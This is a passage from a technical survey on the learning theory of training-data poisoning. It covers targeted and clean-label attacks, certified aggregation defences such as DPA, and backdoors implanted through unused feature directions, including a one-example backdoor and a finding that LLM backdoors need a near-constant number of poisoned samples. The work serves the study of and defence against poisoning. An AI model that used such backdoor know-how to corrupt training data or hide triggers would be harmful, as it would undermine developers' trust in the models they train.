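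If H is infinite, the learner first takes a small random sample from one half of the training data and keeps one classifier from H for each way that H can label this sample. It then chooses among those classifiers using the other half of the data. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the sample contains 50 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most about 10%.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that this method has an excess error of at most 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)), and that no learner can guarantee less than √(dη)/36. The best possible guarantee is therefore of order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor. The upper bound falls below 50% only when dη is less than about one in a million, so it isn't a usable guarantee for realistic amounts of poison. More data doesn't remove the damage, because for every learner there is one fixed source of data on which the attacker can force an excess error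 of order √(dη) at infinitely many training set sizes.

The sampling learner is proper, meaning it always selects a member of H. It also works when some classifier in H is perfect, which gives developers of linear classifiers another option. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its rate of √(dη) is lower than the deterministic proper method's d³η whenever d⁵η is above 1. At η = 0.1%, this holds for any d of at least 4.

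If the attacker can see the learner's random numbers in advance, the learner that samples 100 tosses loses its protection, because the attacker can change exactly the tosses it will use. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this with a learner that first calculates the probability p that the original random learner would guess heads. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and guesses heads if r is at most p.

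In the example with the fair coin, the attacker could move p anywhere between about 42% and 58%. If r is below 0.42, the learner guesses heads whatever the attacker does, and if r is above 0.58, it guesses tails. An attacker who sees r knows whether an attack will succeed, but is no more likely to succeed. A deterministic learner lacks this protection because the attacker can choose a data source on which that learner is weak, whereas here the source is fixed before the learner draws r. The drawback is that the resulting classifier may lie outside H, because it compares r with a separate probability for each input.

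### The value of halving d

The benefit of a smaller class depends on the setting. With η = 0.1%, the rates are:

| Setting | d = 500 | d = 250 | d = 10 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable, worst case: dη | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Agnostic, worst case: √(dη) | 71% | 50% | 10% | 7.1% |
| Linear classifiers, evenly spread inputs: 2πη√d | 14% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The first two rows omit constants and logarithms, and the third is an upper limit on the share of inputs without a guarantee. Halving d halves the worst-case damage in the realizable setting, but reduces it by only 29% in the other two rows.

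A restriction helps only if it prevents more loss of accuracy than it causes. In the realizable setting, reducing d from 500 to 250 saves up to 25 percentage points of accuracy, so a defender could accept a considerable loss of clean accuracy. Reducing d from 10 to 5 saves half a point, and even a slightly unsuitable restriction would cancel that out.

If the restriction excludes every perfect classifier, it also moves the learner from the realizable to the agnostic setting. Hanneke and colleagues' deterministic learner then has a guarantee of C × e + dη, where e is the error of the best classifier in the smaller class and d is that class's VC dimension. Since C is at least 2, reducing d from 10 to 5 improves the guarantee only if e is less than 0.25 percentage points. The randomised learner's guarantee has a coefficient of 1 on e, but its poisoning term is of order √(dη), or 7.1% for d =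 5, which is already more than the 1% for the full class.

A larger reduction in the VC dimension d can be worthwhile even if the restriction itself adds more error. Suppose a defender reduces d from 500 to 50, and the restriction adds 2 percentage points of error. The randomised learner's error rate is then about 24%, compared with 50% for the full class, and 22 of those 24 points come from the attack. A defender who expects targeted attacks therefore gains most by restricting a class that is very large for the amount of poison, even if the restriction rules out the perfect classifier.

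## Correctly labelled poison and the number of clean examples needed

When an attacker can replace training examples, the worst-case error of a targeted attack is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is much less informative when the attacker can add any number of examples but must label them correctly. In that case, a class with VC dimension 3 can be impossible to defend while one with VC dimension 200 is safe.

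### What an attacker can do with correct labels

In the realizable setting, correctly labelled poison has little effect on the expected error of ERM. The true rule fits every example, clean or added, so ERM always finds a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training set, including the clean examples. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) prove in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* that the expected error therefore stays of order (d/n) × log(n/d), where n is the number of clean examples, however many examples the attacker adds. ERM has the same guarantee without an attack.

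The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which chooses each label by comparing all the labellings that H allows, has a better guarantee than ERM on clean data but can do worse on poisoned data. An attacker who sees the clean examples and adds an equal number can raise the algorithm's error to 25%, even for a class with VC dimension 1.

A targeted attacker doesn't need to raise the average error. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, let the attacker see the training set S and one test point x before adding any set A of correctly labelled examples. They measure a learner by its attackable rate:

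attackable rate = probability that, for a random x, some A makes the learner trained on S and A mislabel x

The attacker can choose a different A for each x, so this rate can be far higher than the error rate. It can't be lower, because the attacker can also add nothing.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier labels one interval positive and everything else negative. The true rule labels everything negative, and the learner has 1,000 random clean examples. Suppose the learner picks the longest interval that contains no negative example. It then mislabels the widest gap between neighbouring examples, which is about 0.75% of inputs on average. To attack any other input, the attacker adds negative examples to the wider gaps until the gap around the target is the widest. This works for every input outside the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%.

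A second learner picks the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples, or no interval if there are none. Correctly labelled examples cannot stretch this interval beyond the true one, so they can only correct its mistakes. Both learners use the same class and fit the training data perfectly. They differ only in how they choose among the classifiers that fit.

### Boxes and straight lines

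The second learner's strategy works for any class that is closed under intersection, meaning that the region two of its classifiers both label positive is also the positive region of some classifier in the class. Boxes are one such class, because the overlap of two overlapping boxes is also a box. A box-shaped spam filter, for example, marks an email as spam only if every feature lies within a certain range.

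The learner picks the smallest box that contains all the spam in the training set. Additional spam can enlarge the box only within the true one, and additional legitimate mail changes nothing, so the attackable rate equals the ordinary error rate. Blum and colleagues give the number of clean examples that keeps this rate below α with probability 1 − δ:

n = (21d + 16 ln(3/δ)) / α

Boxes on two features have VC dimension 4, so about 15,000 clean examples are enough for a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. With 100 features, the VC dimension is 200 and the number of examples rises to about 430,000.

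Classes with VC dimension 1 are also safe with a suitable learner, which needs only about 600 examples for the same guarantee. A third safe group is classes with a finite star number, for which any ERM learner is safe. The star number is the largest number of points for which, starting from one classifier, the class can change the label of any one point without changing the others. Thresholds have a star number of 2, because only the nearest point on either side of the threshold can change alone. The choice of learner matters for intervals, which have an infinite star number because a short interval can pick out any one of arbitrarily many points.

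Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, one less than boxes, but Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can make the attackable rate small for straight lines. The proof is easiest to picture with three features and inputs on the surface of a sphere. A flat boundary cuts the sphere in a circle. Suppose the circle and the cap inside it are positive, the rest of the sphere is negative, and all clean examples lie on the circle.

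To attack a test point on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that point, then adds correctly labelled negative examples from the second circle. The training data now contains positive examples from one circle and negative examples from the other. Either circle could be the true boundary, and the test point is positive in one case and negative in the other, so no learner can do better than guess its label, however many clean examples it has.

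### A margin makes linear classifiers learnable

The attack works because clean examples lie on the boundary. If the clean data are at least γ away from the boundary, a simple learner is safe if it divides the space into cells narrower than γ and labels each cell like the training examples in it. The boundary can't pass through a cell that contains clean inputs, so all correctly labelled examples in such a cell have the same label. Once the training set contains one example from such a cell, the attacker can't change the cell's label.

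The drawback is the number of cells. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells and ten features give 10 billion, and the learner needs clean examples from nearly all the cells that contain much of the data. With two features, Blum and colleagues found a better method, for which the number of examples grows only slightly faster than log(1/γ). With many features, exponential growth is unavoidable. They constructed data with a fixed margin on which every learner needs at least

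e^((k−1)/128) / (192α)

clean examples, where k is the number of features and is above 256. For an attackable rate of 1%, this is about 1,300 examples for 1,000 features, 3 million for 2,000 and 8 billion for 3,000. Without an attack, a wide margin makes the number of features almost irrelevant to a linear classifier.

An attacker can make a support vector machine fail on similar data by adding a single example. Almost all the clean examples are negative and sit at a single point, while the rare positive examples are spread over half a sphere. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are nearly all far apart, so a positive test point has no positive training example nearby. The attacker places one negative example just beyond the true boundary, closer to the test point than any positive example. The support vector machine puts its boundary midway between the classes, which leaves the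 test point on the wrong side. On clean data, support vector machines learn linear classifiers about as efficiently as any method can, so good performance without an attack doesn't imply a low attackable rate.

A defender who expects correctly labelled poison should therefore consider the shape of the class as well as its VC dimension. Rules made of ranges work well against this attack, provided the learner chooses the narrowest ranges that fit. A linear classifier needs both a wide margin and few features. Blum and Saless also allow a margin requirement after training by using 1/margin as the measure of complexity in their guarantees for individual predictions.

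These restrictions can limit where the defence is useful. Many tasks can't be captured by a box-shaped classifier, and Blum and colleagues' guarantees assume that some classifier in H is perfect, partly because it is unclear what a "correct" label would mean otherwise. They also left open exactly which classes are safe, since a finite star number is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

### A limited number of poisoned examples

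The attacks on linear classifiers can add as many examples as there are clean ones. If the attacker can add at most t examples, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable, including linear classifiers without a margin. Blum and colleagues' learner, like Hanneke and colleagues', takes a vote among classifiers trained on separate blocks of the data. Blum and colleagues' learner uses 10t + 1 blocks, so the attacker can corrupt fewer than a tenth of the votes.

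The learner needs on the order of dt/α clean examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can succeed with fewer. The method works equally well when the poison is falsely labelled. So when the number of examples is limited, requiring the poison to be correctly labelled doesn't make the defender's task easier in the worst case.

Without an attack, a learner needs n ≈ d/α examples to reach an error of α. Under this result, the largest tolerable t is about N/n, where N is the size of the training set.

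### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi propose that the same ratio applies to every task. Under their conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to label a given test input correctly with some fixed probability, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than the order of N/n poisoned ones for that input. With N = 50,000, the limit is about 500 poisoned examples if n = 100 and about 50 if n = 1,000, up to a constant factor.

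The intuition is that a learner needs n examples to learn the basics of the task. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner rarely gets a clean sample of that size.

The researchers support the conjecture with three cases:

- In the first, perfect features have already sorted the inputs into k groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat it by poisoning about 1/k of the data, for instance by swapping the labels "cat" and "dog".
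- In the second, the learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of m examples, and only about 1/m of the training set concerns any one input.
- In the third, the examples of each of k classes form a bell-shaped cloud. The learner needs at least the order of k/Δ examples, and poisoning the order of Δ/k of the data defeats it, where Δ measures how much closer the test input is to its own class than to the next.

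If the conjecture holds, a defender can improve robustness by reducing n. Prior knowledge about the task reduces n by restricting the learner to a smaller class, which leaves fewer alternatives to rule out. In the worst case n is proportional to d, so halving d would double the amount of poison the learner can tolerate. But if the smaller class contains no classifier that labels the input correctly, no number of examples is enough.

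### Turning data efficiency into robustness

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) converts a data-efficient learner into a robust one. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, also take a vote among models trained on separate parts of the training set. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or deleting one example therefore affects one part and at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two, so

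poisoned examples tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Changing an existing example counts as two steps, a deletion and an addition.

Suppose N = 50,000, each model needs n = 100 examples, and 80% of the models label a test image correctly while the rest agree on one wrong label. DPA can then train 500 models, which vote 400 to 100, and it tolerates about 150 poisoned examples. If n is 1,000, DPA can train only 50 models and tolerates about 15. The tolerance is about 30% of N/n in both cases, and this constant proportion is why the conjecture implies that DPA is close to the best possible defence.

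Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of added or deleted examples at which half of the test images are still certain to receive the correct label:

| Data set | Models | Training examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poison tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
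| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are similar in size, but MNIST tolerates about 50 times as much poison because a model can learn digits from far fewer examples. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using more models reduced the tolerance because each model had too little data.

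*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tests whether a more data-efficient learner makes DPA more robust. The researchers trained the models on the original images and on copies with standard alterations. This builds in the knowledge that such alterations don't change the correct label, and so favours classifiers that ignore them. The models reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and with a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. DPA could therefore use correspondingly more models, and the amount of poison it tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers also trained for longer and with different settings, so the altered images may not account for the whole gain.

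Levine and Feizi found a larger effect with a tighter restriction. They learned general image features from all the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, then trained 1,000 linear classifiers on those features, each with 50 labelled images. One classifier was right 75.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for a full neural network trained on 50 images. The vote of all 1,000 classifiers was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images its prediction was guaranteed to stay the same even if an attacker changed 392 labels. The guarantee covers only changed labels, because an attacker who could alter the images might corrupt the features that all the classifiers share.

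### The cost of splitting the data

DPA is much less attractive for tasks that need a lot of data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) applied it to 1.28 million small images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A single model was 52.5% accurate. Splitting the data among three models reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and splitting it among 16 reduced it to 18.3%. Even with 16 models, the guarantee could cover at most eight poisoned images. Wang and Feizi suggest N/n as a rough limit on the number of models, where N is the number of training examples and n is the number one model needs to approach the target accuracy. A developer can estimate n by training a single model on small fractions of the data.

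The guarantee assumes that one poisoned example is enough to corrupt a model, but real attacks often need more. When Wang and Feizi added a large, visible backdoor trigger to 32 training images, the attack worked 70% of the time on a single model and 23% of the time on a vote among 16. Each of the 16 models had only about two of the poisoned images in its training data. With 384 poisoned images, the vote gave almost no protection.

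*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the parts overlap in a fixed pattern, which allows a more precise count of the votes an attacker can change. This raised the share of test images with a guarantee by at most 3 to 5 percentage points. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to networks of linked data, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses DPA as a baseline.

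### Where the conjecture is too pessimistic

Nobody appears to have published a general proof or refutation of the conjecture, but a calculation shows that it can't hold for every task with noisy labels. Suppose 51% of recipients consider a newsletter spam. A filter needs about 4,100 recorded choices to identify the majority view correctly 90% of the time. With 50,000 choices, N/n is about 12. But "spam" would lead by about 1,000 choices, so an attacker would have to add about 1,000 false ones to overturn a simple majority.

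The gap widens as opinion becomes more evenly split, so no constant factor can remove it. The proof for bell-shaped classes shows only that n is at least of order k/Δ, so it doesn't rule out the same problem. If n is larger, N/n underestimates the tolerable amount of poison.

Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture also overestimates indiscriminate attacks, because it allows separate poison for each test input. On CIFAR-10, an improved version of DPA with 500 models guarantees nothing once 0.5% of the data is poisoned. The strongest indiscriminate attack they cite reduced the accuracy of a single undefended network only from 95% to 81%, by adding 3% poison to its training data. A stronger attack may exist, but they doubt that one could reduce accuracy to zero with 0.5% poison.

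They add that n is usually unknown and doesn't capture everything that matters. In one experiment, they let the attacker use pixel values up to three times the normal maximum when poisoning a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. The clean data, and therefore n, stayed the same, but the rise in error doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

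## Why spare capacity permits backdoors

In an indiscriminate or targeted attack, the attacker usually has to outweigh the clean examples that support the right answer. A backdoor attacker can avoid this by changing only how the classifier treats inputs that never occur in clean data. The attacker's ability to do this depends more on how much of the classifier the clean data leave undetermined than on the size of the hypothesis class.

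### What counts as a backdoor

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a trigger as a rule that changes an input without changing its correct label. Adding an odd phrase to the footer of a spam email is a trigger because the email is still spam. If the correct label is the sign of a linear score ⟨w*, x⟩, adding a vector v with ⟨w*, v⟩ = 0 to every input changes neither the scores nor the correct labels. If every clean input is more than γ from the decision boundary, adding any vector of length up to γ may change the scores but not the correct labels.

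The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, such as "legitimate". They draw m random spam emails, add the trigger to each, label them legitimate and put them in the training set. They know the true rule and the source of the data, but don't need to see the clean training examples. The learner uses ERM in the realizable setting.

For the attack to succeed, some classifier in H must perfectly fit the whole training set, including the poison. The classifier that ERM picks must also, with high probability, give the target label to all but a share α of triggered spam, however many clean examples the learner has. A developer checking such a classifier would see zero training error and, with enough clean data, a test error close to zero.

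### Writing a backdoor in unused directions

Suppose a linear filter without an offset counts D = 1,000 words, but only s = 50 of them occur in clean mail. Every clean email then lies in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 1,000-dimensional space of possible emails. The weights on the other 950 words have no effect on clean mail, so clean data can't determine them.

The attacker picks one of the 950 unused words as the trigger. Suppose positive scores mean spam and the true filter scores clean mail between −10 and 10. If the learner gives the trigger word a weight of −20, the scores of clean mail don't change, but any spam email containing the word scores −10 or less. H therefore contains a filter that classifies all clean mail correctly but lets through all spam containing the trigger.

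This filter's clean error equals the lowest in H, so the earlier limit on reachable classifiers doesn't rule it out, however small ε is.

A direction can be unused even if every word in it appears in clean mail. If "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together in clean mail, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. An email that contains "Hong" alone lies outside the subspace spanned by clean mail, and an attacker can use "Hong" without "Kong" as a trigger.

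The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space lies mostly outside any given low-dimensional subspace. Manoj's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, bounds the part that lies inside. For a random vector of length 1, this part has a length of about √(s/D), which is 0.22 in the example. The part outside has a length of about 0.97, so the learner has plenty of room to fit the backdoor.

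The part inside the subspace can change an email's correct label only if it is at least as long as the margin γ. Keeping it shorter requires D to be at least about s/γ². With s = 50, that is 800 features for a margin of 0.25 and 5,000 for a margin of 0.1. Manoj and Blum's original condition had s × log(s/δ) in place of s, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Manoj's thesis reduces this to s + log(1/δ), which lowers the requirement by a factor of about 6.5 for s = 50 and δ = 5%, ignoring constants.

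Even the improved condition is stricter than necessary. Only the component of the trigger along w* can change a correct label, and for a random direction in 1,000 dimensions that component is typically about 0.03. With a margin of 0.1, a random trigger would therefore nearly always work with 1,000 features, although the theorem requires 5,000.

### Number and fraction

ERM may pick a different filter from the one with a weight of −20, but whatever it picks must fit all m poisoned emails. If m is large enough compared with the VC dimension d, a filter is unlikely to fit them all by luck, so it will probably call nearly all other triggered spam legitimate too. Manoj and Blum show that the attacker needs on the order of

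m = (d + log(1/δ)) / α

poisoned examples. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this formula, so an attacker who has enough poison for a small training set also has enough for a huge one, where it makes up a negligible fraction.

Clean and triggered emails together vary in only 51 directions, the 50 used ones and the trigger, so the relevant value of d is 51, not 1,000. For α = 10%, this lowers m from about 10,000 to about 540. Adding more unused words enlarges the class but doesn't increase m, so it doesn't make the attack harder.

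In fact, one example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider a learner that minimises

½ × (squared length of the weights) + C × (total hinge loss)

where C sets the importance of the loss relative to the penalty. The attacker adds a single example that consists only of the trigger, a vector of length r in an unused direction. The clean loss then depends only on the weights in the used directions, and the poisoned example's loss only on the weight c in the trigger direction. The penalty is a sum of squares, so it splits in the same way. The learner is in effect solving two separate problems, and its predictions on clean data are exactly what they would have been without the poison. No test on clean data could reveal the backdoor.

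The second problem is to minimise c²/2 + C × max(0, 1 − cr). The solution is c = Cr when r is below 1/√C, and c = 1/r above that. Once r passes 1/√C, the poisoned example gets a score of 1. If clean scores lie between −B and B, adding B copies of the poisoned vector to any input then raises its score by B, which is enough to give it the target label.

In the notation used earlier for weight penalties, 1/√C equals √(λN), where N is the number of training examples. With N = 10,000, the poisoned example needs a length of 1 if λ is 0.0001 and 10 if λ is 0.01. A stronger penalty therefore makes the attacker use a more extreme example, which might be easier to notice, though Peinemann and colleagues do not analyse detection. They also cover random directions that clean data do use. The required length in those directions grows with the number of training examples, because the single poisoned example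 has to outweigh them all.

Experiments on language models also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the fraction. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports fine-tuning on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The number needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 1,000 examples, the number rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate.

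### Memorization capacity

The attack on unused directions works because the learner can fit two unrelated rules at once, the true rule on clean data and the attacker's rule on triggered data. Manoj and Blum measure the room for such extra rules by the memorization capacity. This is the largest k for which classifiers in H can label some k separate sets of inputs in all 2^k ways, with one label per set, while each classifier agrees with the true rule on clean data with probability 1.

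Such sets must be irrelevant, meaning that clean data fall in them with probability zero. Otherwise, a classifier that gave one of them the wrong label would make mistakes on clean data. The capacity therefore depends on the true rule and the source of the data as well as on H, whereas the VC dimension depends on H alone.

The memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension. H can label the k sets in every possible way, so it can also label one point from each set in every possible way, and its VC dimension is at least k.

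The capacity and the VC dimension can be equal. Suppose the only clean input is a blank email, correctly labelled "legitimate", and that the filter treats a score of zero as legitimate. A linear filter with no offset gives a blank email a score of zero whatever its weights are. The clean data therefore determine none of the D weights, and the filter can memorise an arbitrary label for each of D different one-word emails. Both the capacity and the VC dimension are D.

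Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about this quantity, where the only sets that count are those a permitted trigger can produce from inputs with the non-target label. The first theorem is that a capacity of at least 1 is enough for a backdoor. Some classifier in H is then right on clean data and assigns all triggered inputs the target label, so ERM can fit the poisoned training set perfectly, and the earlier argument about m applies. With a capacity of k, the attacker can install k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

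The second theorem states that an attack can't succeed if the capacity is zero. If triggered inputs make up a share p of clean data, a backdoor that works on nearly all of them lowers clean accuracy by nearly p, so the classifier can't be almost perfect on clean data. If their share is zero, a successful backdoor means that H contains classifiers that give triggered inputs either label while still classifying clean data correctly. The capacity is then at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

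The last step of this proof has a small gap because it assumes that the backdoored classifier is right on all clean data, while the attacker only needs it to be right on the clean training examples. For example, thresholds on a line have zero capacity, but an attacker can use a trigger that changes every positive input to the point exactly at the threshold, and label that point negative. The learner then moves the threshold up slightly, to below the next clean example, and the backdoor works. Manoj and Blum's example of a class with zero capacity excludes inputs exactly on the boundary.

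### Large classes with no room for a backdoor

The same class can have a very different capacity on different data:

| Class | Clean data | VC dimension | Memorization capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 features, no offset | A blank email | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear, 1,000 features, no offset | A 50-dimensional subspace | 1,000 | At least 950 |
| Linear, 1,000 features, no offset | A filled convex region | 1,000 | 0 |
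| Up to 10 boundaries on a line, starting with either label | Evenly spread, true rule has 4 boundaries | 11 | At least 3 |

In the second row, each of the D − s unused directions can hold one backdoor with a weight large enough to override the rest of the score.

The third row describes data that fill a convex region, such as a ball, on both sides of the true boundary. Any other flat boundary through the region leaves a wedge between itself and the true one. The wedge has some volume, so clean inputs fall in it, and the other boundary misclassifies them. Only the true classifier is right on all the clean data, so the attacker has no alternative that is equally accurate. The class has the same VC dimension as before, and a targeted attacker may still do a lot of damage, but no attacker can add a backdoor without lowering accuracy on clean data.

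In the last row, the clean data cover the whole line, but the class still has spare capacity because a classifier can label a single point differently from its surroundings by adding a boundary on either side of it. If the class allows k boundaries and the true rule uses s of them, the class can memorise at least (k − s)/2 points, rounded down. A trigger would have to turn every input into exactly the same number, which the theory allows but which would be unusual for a trigger.

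A restriction therefore prevents these backdoors by removing the freedom that clean data leave, and merely lowering the VC dimension may achieve nothing. Suppose the defender of the 1,000-word filter drops 500 words at random. On average, the filter loses 25 of its 50 useful words, which may greatly reduce its accuracy, and keeps 475 unused words that an attacker can exploit. Dropping the 950 unused words instead would not reduce accuracy, and it would leave no spare capacity if the clean data span the remaining 50 dimensions. However, the unused directions are hard to find when the training data may already contain the trigger.

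The VC dimension becomes decisive again if the attacker can't choose the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who alters the model itself instead of its training data. The trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary input distribution, and the altered model may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

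Their defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, trains classifiers on many small samples of these labelled inputs, and takes a vote of the classifiers on the input in question, much as Hanneke and colleagues do against targeted poisoning. If the result differs from the model's label, the defender rejects the input. The chance of a wrong decision is of order dε, and no defender can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Unused directions don't help the attacker here, because a random trigger looks like any other clean input. An attacker who knows the trigger before choosing the original model can defeat every detector, even for a class with VC dimension 1.

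### Making the backdoor visible

The bound on a linear classifier's weights, described earlier, limits how much each example can add to the loss. Manoj and Blum show that it can also expose a backdoor. Suppose the best classifier for the clean data has margin γ, the learner allows only weight vectors of length at most 1/γ, and the trigger has length at most γ. Once the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples, every permitted classifier has a positive hinge loss.

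The proof compares a spam email with its triggered copy. For a loss of zero, the original must score at least 1 and the copy at most −1, so the trigger has to lower the score by at least 2. But the weights have length at most 1/γ, so a trigger of length γ can change the score by at most γ × 1/γ = 1. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.2, the learner can fit the clean data perfectly with weights of length 5. To fit the triggered copies perfectly too, it would need the trigger to have a length of at least 0.4, twice what the attacker may use.

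Ignoring constants, the theorem requires (R²/γ² + log(1/δ))/α² poisoned examples, where R is the greatest length of an input. With R = 1, γ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and δ = 5%, that is about 175, regardless of the number of features. The bound removes no decision rule from the class, so the memorization capacity stays the same. The bound works only because the learner also requires every example to score at least 1 on the correct side.

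A developer who expects a loss of zero and can't reach it knows that something is wrong, but not which emails to remove. A single accidental labelling mistake can also keep the loss above zero. The developer also has to know the clean margin in advance. If they allowed weights of length 10 instead of 5, a trigger of length 0.2 could change a score by 2, and the proof would no longer apply. The theorem doesn't cover longer triggers either, and an attacker can add one in an unused direction without changing any correct label.

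Adversarial training is a more general method. The learner counts an example as a mistake if any permitted trigger would make the classifier mislabel it, which penalises classifiers that respond to triggers. This count is called the robust error. To avoid mistakes on the clean spam emails, a filter must label every triggered version of them as spam, but the poisoned examples require it to label triggered spam as legitimate. If there are many poisoned examples, every classifier has a high robust error, and the developer can reject the data. If the robust error is low, the classifier is robust to all the permitted triggers. This guarantee assumes that the learner knows which triggers are possible and has enough data for the size of the class.

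Manoj and Blum tested this with a small neural network on handwritten digits. The trigger was a faint X in the corner of the image, and the target label was 0. During adversarial training, the learner allowed for changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Poisoned share of training set | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Robust training error, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
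|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

Ordinary training gave a clean test error of 1% to 2% throughout, so adversarial training added about one percentage point of error without an attack. Adversarial training stopped the backdoor almost completely at every level of poison. It was less useful for detecting low levels of poison, since a developer who had never trained on clean digits might not find a robust error of 13% suspicious.

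Manoj and Blum also prove that removing the poisoned examples and learning a robust classifier are nearly the same problem. If a developer can filter out enough of the poison, adversarial training on the rest gives a robust classifier. Conversely, a developer with a robust learning method can filter the data by splitting the training set in half, training a classifier on each half, and deleting the examples in each half that the other half's classifier gets wrong. The second result holds when poison makes up at most a sixth of the data and the learning method can tolerate twice as much poison as the data contains.

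### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorems assume that some classifier in H is perfect on clean data, but noisy labels don't protect a learner that has unused directions. Suppose the best linear filter makes 200 mistakes on the clean training emails, and the attacker adds 100 poisoned ones. The same filter with a large weight on the trigger makes 200 mistakes in total, so the filter that ERM picks can make at most 200. Every filter makes at least 200 mistakes on the clean emails, so the one ERM picks must fit all 100 poisoned ones.

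The requirement that the attacker achieve zero training error matters more, because it makes zero capacity look safer than it is. A memorization capacity of zero rules out only backdoors that cause no errors on the clean training data, so one that causes a few errors may still be possible. Suppose ten of 10,000 clean emails contain a certain word, and all ten are spam. The attacker adds the word to 100 other spam emails and labels them legitimate. A filter with a large negative weight on the word gets the ten clean emails wrong and fits all the poison. If that filter makes no other mistakes, ERM makes at most ten in total, so it fits at least 90 of the poisoned emails. The backdoor lowers accuracy on the clean training data by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a developer is unlikely to notice.

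Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, replace the distinction between used and unused directions with a gradual scale. They study linear models with an L2 penalty, where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. The clouds overlap, so no classifier is perfect, and clean data can vary in every direction. For a squared loss, and a trigger along one of the data's principal directions that is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the trigger's influence on the model increases with

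1 / (λ + τσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the clean data in the trigger's direction and τ is a positive constant that depends on the data and the penalty. The most damaging trigger of a given strength therefore lies in the direction where clean data vary least. In an unused direction σ² is zero, and only the penalty resists the attack. With λ = 0.01 and τ close to 1, the expression is about 100 for an unused direction and about 1 for a direction with a variance of 1.

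Flynn and colleagues also find that strengthening the trigger in the training data first raises and then lowers the success rate if the attacker has to use a fixed trigger strength later. The single-example attack shows why the rate eventually falls, since the learned weight is 1/r once the poisoned example's length r exceeds 1/√C. A longer example therefore leaves a smaller weight, which reduces the effect of a trigger of fixed length. Clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger, because the model can fit the poisoned examples with less distortion of the rest.

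Manoj and Blum's theorems don't automatically cover neural networks, because the VC dimension doesn't explain how well such networks perform on new data. But Flynn and colleagues found the same patterns in ResNet-18, a common image network, trained to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 5% of the training set poisoned. The backdoor worked best in directions where the photographs varied least and at a moderate trigger strength.

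## Measured effects of model complexity on backdoors

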